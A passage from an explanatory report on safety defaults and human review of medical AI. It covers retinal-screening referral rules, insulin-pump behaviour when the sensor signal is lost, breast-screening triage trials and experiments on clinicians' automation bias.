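In the last row, a review is as burdensome as an unnecessary trip. Handing the case over for review then has no advantage over the other options, so the software should refer everyone whose probability of disease is above about 9%. A clinic is in roughly this position if it can get a specialist's opinion only by sending the patient to one.

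The rule as written assumes that the specialist is always right. If the specialist misses one in five cases of disease, a review has an expected loss of 2 plus 20 × p, and the software should hand over only when p is between 2.5% and 27%. Above that range, it is safer to refer the patient for a full examination than to have the specialist review the photograph. The rule also depends on p being accurate. A system that assigns 1% to patients whose true risk is 10% will clear people it should have handed over.

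IDx-DR gives no result when image quality is poor, but it gives a firm answer on any usable image, including one near the borderline. For a rejected image, the software has no estimate of p, and the best available substitute is the rate among similar patients, which was 30% in the American trial. Using the point values above, sending those patients home would lose an average of 30 points each, while referring them would lose 7. Referral is therefore the better choice, which agrees with the FDA's instruction.

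Whether a specialist should look at a rejected image before the patient is referred, as in Google's revised protocol, depends on how often a specialist can read images the software can't. A remote look adds 2 points, and it avoids an unnecessary trip only if the image is readable and the patient is healthy. If a referral counts for 7 points, the specialist would have to read at least 29% of the rejected images for the remote look to be worthwhile. Hunfeld and colleagues' figures suggest that ophthalmologists could read only about one in six, so that hospital would have done better to refer patients directly or, for even fewer points, take another photograph. But if the specialist is far away and an unnecessary trip counts for 30 points, reading one in ten is enough. Google's change therefore makes sense in rural Thailand, even if it would make little difference in a city clinic next to an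 eye hospital.

### When a pump loses the glucose signal

Chow's rule does not account for what happens to the patient while waiting for a reviewer. This omission usually matters little in retinopathy screening, and a prescription renewal can often wait for a doctor too, but with an insulin pump the wait may be the most dangerous part.

In an automated insulin system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a controller calculates the dose, and a pump delivers it. A missing input causes the same problem whether or not the controller is AI that learns from data.

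The Omnipod 5, made by Insulet, is a tubeless pump with the controller software installed on the part that the user wears. The FDA (2025) cleared a version of the algorithm on 3 December. Users can choose a manual mode, in which the algorithm is off, or an automated mode, in which it sets the insulin delivery from recent glucose readings. According to the device summary on Innolitics' site, a lost signal in automated mode has these consequences:

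1. The system stays in full automated mode if the interruption lasts less than 20 minutes.
2. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it switches to a state called "Automated: Limited".
3. In this state, it delivers no more than the basal rate, the steady background dose programmed in advance.
4. When a valid reading arrives, it resumes full automation.

The same limit applies while a new sensor warms up. The 20-minute delay prevents a brief radio fault from changing the treatment, and it has little downside. Even if the controller had been delivering 2 units an hour, it would deliver less than 0.7 units in that time.

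The limit on the rate is harder to choose. Suppose a user's programmed basal rate is 1 unit an hour, each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL, and glucose is 140 mg/dL when the signal disappears for five hours. The amount of insulin the user needs in that time depends on things the pump cannot measure, such as exercise earlier in the day or the start of an infection. The table compares two possible defaults.

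| Insulin needed per hour | Glucose after five hours at the programmed rate | Glucose after five hours with no insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units (after exercise) | 20 mg/dL | 220 mg/dL |
| 1.0 unit (a normal night) | 140 mg/dL | 340 mg/dL |
| 1.6 units (during an infection) | 260 mg/dL | 460 mg/dL |

The arithmetic is crude, because insulin takes hours to act fully and the body resists a steep fall in glucose. But it shows why no default is safe for everyone. The programmed rate could be fatal for the user who exercised, since glucose below 70 mg/dL is already too low. Stopping insulin is worse than continuing at the programmed rate for the other two users, and a person without insulin can also develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

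It also shows why a maximum makes more sense than a fixed rate. The errors in the first and last rows of the programmed-rate column are both 3 units, but too much insulin leads to an emergency much sooner than too little. Capping the fallback at the programmed rate rules out the large doses the controller might give with current readings, but still allows a dose below that rate. The cap doesn't fully protect the user who exercised, because the programmed rate may be too high that night.

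How well the fallback works then depends on a rate that the user and a clinician chose, perhaps months earlier. Nobody has much reason to check that rate while the automated mode is working well. If the user has since lost weight or become more active, the rate may be wrong when the pump reverts to it. A clinic could reduce this risk by reviewing the programmed rate at every visit, even for patients who almost never use it.

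### Who hears the alarm

A fallback rate is temporary, so somebody has to find out that the signal is gone. In a hospital this would be a nurse, but at home it is usually the person with diabetes or a parent, either of whom may be asleep.

The user who exercised receives 0.6 units an hour too much, enough to lower glucose by 24 mg/dL an hour. At that rate, glucose would fall from 140 to 70 in just under three hours. An alarm in the first hour would leave time for a finger-prick test and some sugar, but an alarm after four hours might come too late for the user to respond. If the system sounded an alarm for every missing reading, though, users would learn to silence it, much as doctors learn to dismiss interaction alerts. The designer has to weigh both risks when choosing the delay. A lower fallback rate allows a longer delay.

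The return to automation is also a default. The Omnipod 5 resumes full automated delivery once it has a valid reading, without waiting for the user to approve. This spares a sleeping user hours on an insulin rate that may not meet their needs. But the dose then depends on the sensor's accuracy just after an interruption, so the test for a "valid" reading has to be strict.

### Two regulations for one dose

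The components of an insulin system can come from different companies, and American law regulates them separately. The FDA's *Classification of the Alternate Controller Enabled Infusion Pump* (2022) created section 880.5730 for pumps that take commands from another device. Medtronic's MiniMed 780G is one such pump, according to Innolitics. The FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) created section 862.1356 for the software that calculates the dose. Tandem Diabetes Care's applications for its t:slim X2 pump and Control-IQ software led to the two rules.

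| | Pump (880.5730) | Controller (862.1356) |
|---|---|---|
| If communication fails or returns | Therapy must stay safe, for example at a safe rate programmed in advance | Therapy must stay safe |
| If data arrive outside the specified limits | The pump must continue to operate safely | The controller must continue to operate safely |
| What the device must log | All drug delivery; commands and confirmations; malfunctions; alarms and acknowledgements; connections made and lost | Commands and confirmations; malfunctions, including those that connected devices report; alarms and acknowledgements; connections made and lost |

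Manufacturers also have to test what happens to important events during an interruption. Suppose the controller orders a dose just before the connection fails, and the pump delivers it. If the controller treats the dose as undelivered and repeats the order when the connection returns, the user gets twice the insulin. The two devices must also share information about their condition, such as a low battery or an error, because a fallback rate is useless if the pump has no power or the tube is blocked.

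Neither rule sets a time limit, a fallback rate or an alarm delay. The FDA judges each manufacturer's choices from its tests and can require data collected after the product goes on sale. This flexibility is reasonable, because a safe rate differs between a child and an adult, and other drugs would need other defaults. But users who change brands can't assume the new system will behave like the old one when the signal fails.

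The controller rule also limits which sensors can supply a controller's glucose readings and which pumps can receive its commands. The FDA must have cleared these devices under the matching rules, unless it accepts another type. Without this limit, the manufacturer of a well-tested controller could not know how a connected pump would behave after losing contact.

The FDA put the pumps, the controllers and the retinal software all in class II, so the class alone is little guide to the right default. The specific requirements for each type of device are a better guide, and those for pumps and controllers cover lost connections in much more detail than those for retinal software cover missing results.

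### Logs that can locate a fault

When several companies are involved, it can be hard to find out who caused a wrong dose. The FDA lists this as a risk to health in its pump rule and requires validated logging to control it.

Suppose a user wakes with dangerously low glucose. The controller's log shows that it ordered 0.5 units at 2:05, received no confirmation, and repeated the order at 2:10. The pump's log shows that it delivered both doses. Together, the logs suggest that a confirmation was lost and that the controller repeated the order too readily. With only the controller's log, an investigator couldn't tell whether the user had received 0.5 units or 1 unit. The controller rule also requires a plan for dividing complaints, investigations and injury reports between the manufacturers, so that they can't simply blame each other.

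These logs are more useful for reconstructing events than the override logs for drug-interaction alerts, because machines record nearly everything and nobody has to type a reason. They still have some of the same limits. An alarm acknowledged at 3 a.m. shows somebody pressed a button, but not whether that person was awake enough to check their glucose. The rules require the devices to keep the records for "an adequate period" without giving a number, whereas the European AI Act sets a minimum of six months.

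The FDA's special requirements for retinal software do not include an event log. IDx-DR has one anyway that records each transaction with the company's server. But a patient with an unusable image would be harmed later, if nobody ever examined the eye. A clinic that wants to know whether its default works has to check the list of patients without a result against the eye specialist's appointments, and call those who never went.

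## Breast screening: a risk score that sets the number of readers

In breast screening, software can assign a risk tier to each output of a model, whereas the FDA's matrix and the European device classes assign one tier to an entire use of a model. The software scores every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) for the risk of cancer, and the score determines how many radiologists read the mammogram.

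European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, and many countries are short of breast radiologists. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one woman in 100, so most of that work confirms that nothing is wrong. A risk score lets a programme reserve the second reader for the scans most likely to need one. But the software's errors and the human checks are then no longer independent. If the software overlooks a cancer and gives the scan a low score, only one radiologist, rather than two, has a chance to notice it.

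### One reader or two

The largest randomised test of this idea is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), at four sites in southwest Sweden. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the scan to standard double reading or to reading supported by Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scored the scan from 1 to 10, and its makers had calibrated it to put about a tenth of scans at each score.

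| Score | Label | Readers | What the readers saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | Low risk | One | The score |
| 8 to 9 | Intermediate | One | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| 10 | High | Two | The score, and marks on suspicious areas |
| Top 1% (above about 9.8) | Extra high, "10H" | Two | The same, with an instruction to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm |

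Readers saw the score in the worklist and again beside the image, before they decided. The marks stayed hidden until the reader switched them on at the end. Readers could refer a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

The 342 scans on which the software failed went to standard double reading by default. This default works well as long as the programme employs enough radiologists to read every scan twice. If a programme had cut its staff to match the lower workload, a long breakdown would create a backlog.

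### Results from 105,934 women

The researchers randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022 and excluded 19 from the analysis. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which took two years of follow-up to count. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported this outcome later, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

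| | With AI | Standard double reading | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 | |
| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 1.29 (1.09 to 1.51) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% | 1.01 (0.91 to 1.11) |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) | 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18) |
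| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) | |

The workload figure counts readings rather than hours, and a reading with scores and marks may take longer than one without.

The trial aimed to show that AI support is not inferior, with a margin of 20%. The upper end of the confidence interval for interval cancers therefore had to stay below 1.20, and it was 1.18, so the trial narrowly met its target. The data make an increase of more than 18% unlikely, but they don't establish a decrease. The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds* correctly reported that the rate was about 12% lower in the AI group. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* adds that the difference was not statistically significant.

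Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI support than without (338 against 262), but the rates correspond to only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Chance affects both differences, but most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have been found at a later screening, and finding them earlier may spare women harsher treatment. Others might never have caused harm, and doctors call the detection of such cancers overdiagnosis. Detecting either kind raises sensitivity, so the increase from 73.8% to 80.5% may overstate the benefit.

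The types of cancer are fairly reassuring on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and there was no increase in low-grade in situ cancers, which are still confined to where they started and are the least likely to progress. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade.

### What MASAI cannot separate

Screening in the AI group differed from screening in the control group in several ways at once: readers saw a score, most scans had one reader instead of two, marks pointed to suspicious areas, and a special instruction applied to the top 1%. The trial therefore measures only the combined effect of these changes.

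This matters to a hospital that wants only part of the package. Suppose the scores and marks led to 90 extra cancers being detected, and removing the second reader caused 14 to be missed. The net gain would be the 76 that Hernström and colleagues observed. A hospital that introduced the marks and kept two readers would do better than MASAI, while one that only dropped the second reader would do worse than it does now. A trial would need more groups to separate these effects.

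Some indirect evidence suggests that the marks and scores matter. Hernström and colleagues cite a Spanish study in which two radiologists read every scan with AI support, so the AI did not reduce the number of readers. Among women who had ordinary mammograms, cancer detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000. However, the comparison group was earlier patients, which is a much weaker design than randomisation.

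The number of cancers missed because there is no second reader depends on how many cancers get a low score. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of a commercial model on past Norwegian scans. The older version gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under the Swedish rule, about 13 in 100 of these cancers would go to a single reader with the older version. If a single reader missed one in five of the cancers sent to them, the programme would miss two or three in 100 of these cancers with the older version and about one in 100 with the newer.

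A software update can therefore change how many cancers get a second reader even if the hospital's protocol stays the same. A programme that assigns tiers by score should recheck the scores after each update. The share of interval cancers that scored 10, however, was about 45% with both versions.

MASAI also used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and 16 radiologists, most of them experienced. Programmes with other equipment or less experienced readers can't assume they would get the same results.

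### The PRAIM safety net

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied a different arrangement at 12 sites in the German screening programme. Their study, PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Two radiologists still read every scan regardless of tier, but the tier changed what they were told and when.

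The software, Vara MG, labelled the least suspicious scans (57% of the total) "normal" in the worklist before anyone had read them. It classed 1.5% as highly suspicious and gave no opinion on the rest, much as a system following Chow's rule hands over its doubtful cases. The researchers call the check on highly suspicious scans a safety net. The radiologist first read the scan without help. If they judged it unremarkable, the software showed a warning with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the warning.

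Because the radiologist commits to a judgement before the warning appears, the system records both what the human thought alone and what the human did after seeing the machine's opinion. In MASAI the readers saw the score first, so nobody can reconstruct their unaided judgement. The German records for the 260,739 women in the AI group look like this:

| Step | Scans | Share of the previous step |
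|---|---|---|
| The software rated the scan highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% |
| A radiologist judged it unremarkable and got the warning | 2,233 | 56% |
| The radiologist accepted the warning | 1,077 | 48% |
| The woman was recalled | 541 | 50% |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 | 38% |

Roughly one warning in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, for a total of 204 cancers. These were 12% of the cancers found in the AI group, and 142 were invasive. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed them. That claim may be slightly too strong, because a second radiologist also read each scan and could have flagged the cancer on their own.

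Radiologists accepted almost half the warnings, whereas prescribers in the 2023 figures overrode 98% of medication alerts. This may be because the safety net interrupted only about one examination in 117, pointed to a particular spot, and appeared while the radiologist still had the image open. Radiologists may also have accepted warnings more readily because a consensus conference of at least three radiologists would look at the scan before anyone recalled the woman. The conference dismissed about half of the accepted warnings.

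The 1,156 rejected warnings are harder to judge. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that each of these overrides could have spared a woman needless tests or missed a chance to find a cancer early. They report no reasons for the rejections. But follow-up over two to three years will show which of these women developed cancer, a check that most override logs lack. If even 5% did, that would be about 58 cancers.

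### Radiologists who chose their own group

PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists could open each scan in the AI-supported viewer or their usual one, and a scan counted in the AI group if at least one of its two readers reported it in the AI viewer.

During the study, the researchers learned that some radiologists used the "normal" label to choose which viewer to use. They read the scans with that label quickly in the AI viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the others. They did this because the AI viewer at first had no synchronised zoom, which enlarges all four images at once, and because annotations did not transfer well between viewers at consensus conferences. This moved suspicious scans into the control group, where they would raise the number of cancers.

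Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated each scan's probability of being in the AI group from who read it and whether the software had labelled it normal, then gave the most weight to scans that could easily have been in either group.

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 | |
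| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (5.7 to 30.8) |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 | |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to 1.7) |

The adjustment more than doubles the advantage in detection and reverses the result for recalls. It may well be right, since the bias it corrects is well documented. But the conclusion that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical model, whereas the comparable finding in MASAI depends on random allocation. Eisemann and colleagues also tested the model with a placebo analysis that should show no effect. It gave a difference of 0.8%, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, which does not rule out a moderate bias. Staff of Vara, which sells the software, co-wrote the paper.

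Overdiagnosis is a larger concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. About 60% of the additional cancers in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women) were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that are still confined to the milk ducts and sometimes never become dangerous.

### Does a "normal" label lower vigilance?

A radiologist who knows that software has labelled a scan normal may look less carefully. Both research teams wanted some of this effect. Hernström and colleagues intended the score to create a "beneficial bias", with readers raising fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and searching harder on high-risk ones. Eisemann and colleagues write that the "normal" label may reduce recalls by exploiting automation bias. Under Article 14 of the European AI Act, by contrast, overseers should guard against automation bias.

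PRAIM allows a rough test of the objection because the software also rated the control group's scans. The rates below are calculated from the published counts for scans labelled normal.

| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Scans labelled normal | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 scans | 1.3 | 2.3 |

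Radiologists in the AI group were willing to contradict the label, and sent 8,032 of these scans to a conference. Yet they found only 20 cancers, compared with about 36 expected at the control group's rate. Lower vigilance could explain the gap, but so could chance, because the numbers are small. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a "normal" scan may also have switched to the viewer with the better zoom, which would have moved the cancer into the control group. Some control readers had seen the label in the worklist. Even if lower vigilance explained the entire gap, the loss would be about 16 cancers, compared with the 204 that followed safety-net warnings.

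Reading times are also inconclusive. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans labelled normal, 30 on unlabelled scans and 99 on those in the safety net. They may have been careless with the scans labelled normal, or those scans may have been easier to read. Reading times from the control group would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the researchers couldn't measure them.

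Readers in MASAI recalled only 38.9% of the women in the 10H group, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms, so they did not follow high scores blindly. The best evidence that single readers also checked low-scoring scans carefully is the interval-cancer rate, which would have risen if they had passed large numbers of scans without reading them properly. A smaller number of missed cancers among low-scoring scans could still be hidden by extra cancers found among high-scoring ones.

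The Swedish readers did not visibly get worse as they became familiar with the software. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which found 1.2 times as many cancers with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 1.5). The ratio for the whole trial was 1.29. Hernström and colleagues suggest that it rose because readers learned to use the software and came to trust it more. The rise is small enough to be chance, and more trust would do harm wherever the score is wrong. Neither study deliberately gave readers wrong scores, as an experiment on automation bias in mammography has done.

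### Scans that nobody reads

If radiologists add little by reading scans labelled normal, a programme could stop having them read those scans. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if the software had cleared those scans by itself. Readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and adjusted cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 4.9 to 29.9). In the AI group, 20 women's cancers would have been missed and 1,905 women would have been spared a recall, or about 95 recalls avoided for each cancer missed.

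Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues (*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis for breast*, 2026) tested such a system on 31,301 women in Spain between 2022 and 2024. In the AI arm, scans that the software rated low risk counted as normal without human reading, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. The same women's scans also went through standard double reading in parallel, so no woman depended on the software alone.

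The AI strategy cut the workload by 63.6% and raised cancer detection from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000, an increase of 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 24.4). But recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0 to 20.6) and failed the non-inferiority test. (Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, gives the recall rates as 4.8% and 5.5% but says they passed the test, contradicting the published abstract.) The increase in recalls came from ordinary mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both detection and recalls stayed about the same.

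Other researchers are more cautious. Jessie Gommers told The Straits Times that the Swedish results do "not support replacing health-care professionals with AI". A trial of nearly 700,000 women in England will test whether one specialist is enough for most scans, but a specialist will still see every scan, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*.

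A programme that stopped reading low-risk scans would also find it harder to notice when the software got worse. Its log would no longer contain cases like the 20 cancers that German radiologists found despite the label. Reading a random sample would help little, because radiologists in PRAIM found only one or two cancers in every 10,000 such scans. A programme that checked 1,000 a month would expect to find one cancer every four to eight months, too few to reveal a trend. It would have to rely mainly on interval cancers, which take up to two years to appear.

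## Experiments on whether clinicians catch wrong outputs

To find out whether clinicians notice wrong outputs, researchers have planted errors in AI outputs, or in advice that looked like AI. If a model is wrong in a share e of cases, and the reviewer catches a share c of those errors, the residual error rate is

e × (1 − c)

As in the collapsed-lung example, the catch rate c must be measured on cases where the AI is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything from a model that is wrong 5% of the time will be right 95% of the time but catch none of the errors. For the same reason, figures on how often doctors agree with an AI, like those for prescription renewals in Utah, can't be used as c.

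### Radiologists given false categories

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram appeared with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

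| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to Diagnostic Imaging, the inexperienced group was 11 radiologists who had read mammograms for an average of five months. They were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in practice would lead to needless tests. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

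Nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion, so we can't tell how many of the 12 the radiologists would have rated wrongly on their own. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience may protect readers better against some false alarms than the mammography results suggest, although 30 readings per group is a small sample.

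### Explanations of a biased model

Regulators have suggested that a model should explain its outputs so that users can spot its mistakes. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help in a randomised survey published in JAMA in 2023. The participants were 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

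Each clinician first saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. Three of the six used a standard model, and three used one the researchers had made systematically biased. About half the clinicians also saw an explanation, an image highlighting the parts of the X-ray the model had used.

The areas highlighted in the explanations should have shown clinicians that the models were biased. One model tended to diagnose heart failure in overweight people, and its explanation pointed to body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Another diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age such as bone density. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some clinicians accepted that diagnosis even though the highlighted areas were outside the lungs.

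| Diagnostic accuracy | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

With the biased model, explanations raised accuracy by 2.3 percentage points (95% CI −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but they didn't come close to undoing the harm. The biased model lowered accuracy by about four times as much as the standard model raised it, so a hospital that used both equally often would have had higher accuracy using neither.

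### Trained physicians and faulty ChatGPT advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

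Half the physicians received the six recommendations unaltered, and the other half received them with serious errors that the researchers had inserted into three. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the diagnostic reasoning. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with faulty advice, a difference of 14.0 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

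These averages probably cover all six cases. If so, they understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. The three sound recommendations should have helped both groups equally, so the three faulty ones would account for the whole gap. The share of correct first diagnoses on those three cases would then have been about 62%.

Part of the gap arose because the control group had correct advice on every case, not because faulty advice did harm. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. It also can't show whether the course was useful, because every physician had taken it, but physicians still missed many errors after a course of this length.

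### Answering before seeing the AI

One proposed remedy is for clinicians to record their own judgement before they see the AI's output, as radiologists did with the PRAIM safety net. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that used this order with 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician was given 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines and a textbook and cites the passages it used. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

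Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But in 48 of the 736 decisions the physician had been right and CORA was wrong, and in 17 of those the physician gave up the correct answer. Nearly all of these reversals followed a citation that looked convincing:

| Physician right, CORA wrong | Decisions | Kept the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Physician judged that no citation supported CORA | 25 | 23 (92%) |
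| Physician judged that at least one did | 23 | 8 (35%) |

Physicians had trouble telling a passage that proved the answer from one that was only about the right disease. The numbers are small. Chanda and colleagues also did not vary the citations at random, so the questions with convincing citations may also have been the harder ones. No group saw CORA's answer first, so the study can't show how much it helped physicians to answer first.

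*From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial that compared giving clinicians the AI's opinion first with giving it second. Those who got it first scored 85% and those who got it second scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. On final diagnoses and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The AI scored 87% on its own, though, so the trial mainly tested how well clinicians use good advice.

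Answering before seeing the AI's advice may matter more when the advice is bad. In *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, trainee teachers who first made their own plan were less likely to copy a misleading recommendation, and the benefit was concentrated in cases where the AI was wrong. They were not clinicians, but the result fits the theory that people who have already written down an answer can compare the advice with it. Answering first may therefore reduce accuracy somewhat when the AI is right and improve it somewhat when the AI is wrong.

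### Showing or hiding doubtful outputs

Dratsch suggested to the RSNA that a system could show the probability of each output, and that users should learn how it reasons and feel accountable for their own decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested something close to the first idea in a randomised trial of 72 AI-trained physicians. The physicians again had six cases and three planted errors, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families.

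The group with these signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging result for any of the remedies, but the trial can't separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. Qazi and colleagues also planted the errors themselves. Other models may detect a planted error more easily than one of ChatGPT's own, because models that learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. The light would then be green even though ChatGPT's answer was wrong.

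A system could instead hide its low-confidence outputs. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians and 45 real cases of respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. Half of the clinicians saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of its wrong predictions. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so the filter caught every error, which no real filter would. They also hid a few correct predictions to make the test a little more realistic. The results below are for the conditions on which the model's prediction was wrong or hidden.

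| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Wrong prediction hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the model's errors ended the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still left more patients untreated than they did without AI. When the model gave no prediction about pneumonia, they may have taken this as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had ticked a box confirming that it wasn't. Chow's rule for handing over doubtful cases relies on the human judging them as well as usual, and this experiment suggests that clinicians may not. In respiratory failure the change is for the worse, because missing a treatment may well do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

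Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among those who hadn't. Jabbour and colleagues treat this as exploratory because the experienced users were also older and more often physicians. It is still a reason to train staff on what an abstention means before the software goes live.

### Catch rates for a risk estimate

Three of the experiments give a rough value for c. In the table, an invented model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong.

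| Experiment | Catch rate c | Errors left out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced readers | 20% | 40 |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced readers | 25% | 38 |
| Dermatology questions with CORA | 34% | 33 |
| Mammograms, very experienced readers | 46% | 27 |
| Respiratory failure, wrong predictions shown | About 50% | 25 |

Physicians caught 31 of CORA's 92 errors, or 34%. In 44 of the 92 cases, the physician's first answer was also wrong, and none of those physicians reached the right answer. Among the cases where the physician's first answer was right, the rate was 65%, but a hospital has to deal with both kinds of case.

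Every value is well below the 80% assumed for the reviewer in the collapsed-lung example. With a catch rate of 46%, the hospital in that example should expect between five and six harmed patients a year instead of two. These figures don't belong in a hospital's own risk file because the tasks differ too much. But a manufacturer that assumes 80% or more should have to show where the number came from.

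As the collapsed-lung example suggested, some of the AI's errors will be on cases that humans also find hard. Clinicians in the respiratory study made the correct decision only 62% of the time without AI. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), physicians working alone on complex sepsis cases chose the best treatment in 106 of 225 decisions (47%).

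To measure c locally to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital needs around 100 wrong outputs. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, finding that many means independently determining the correct answer for about 5,000 outputs. It would be quicker to add old cases with known answers and deliberately wrong outputs to the reviewers' work, as long as nothing from those cases can reach a real patient.

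### Correct advice that clinicians reject

The formula e × (1 − c) assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output, but they do. Dratsch's radiologists gave a wrong category about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right. If w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with something wrong, the total error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

The counts that Chanda and colleagues published are enough to fill this in.

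| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |

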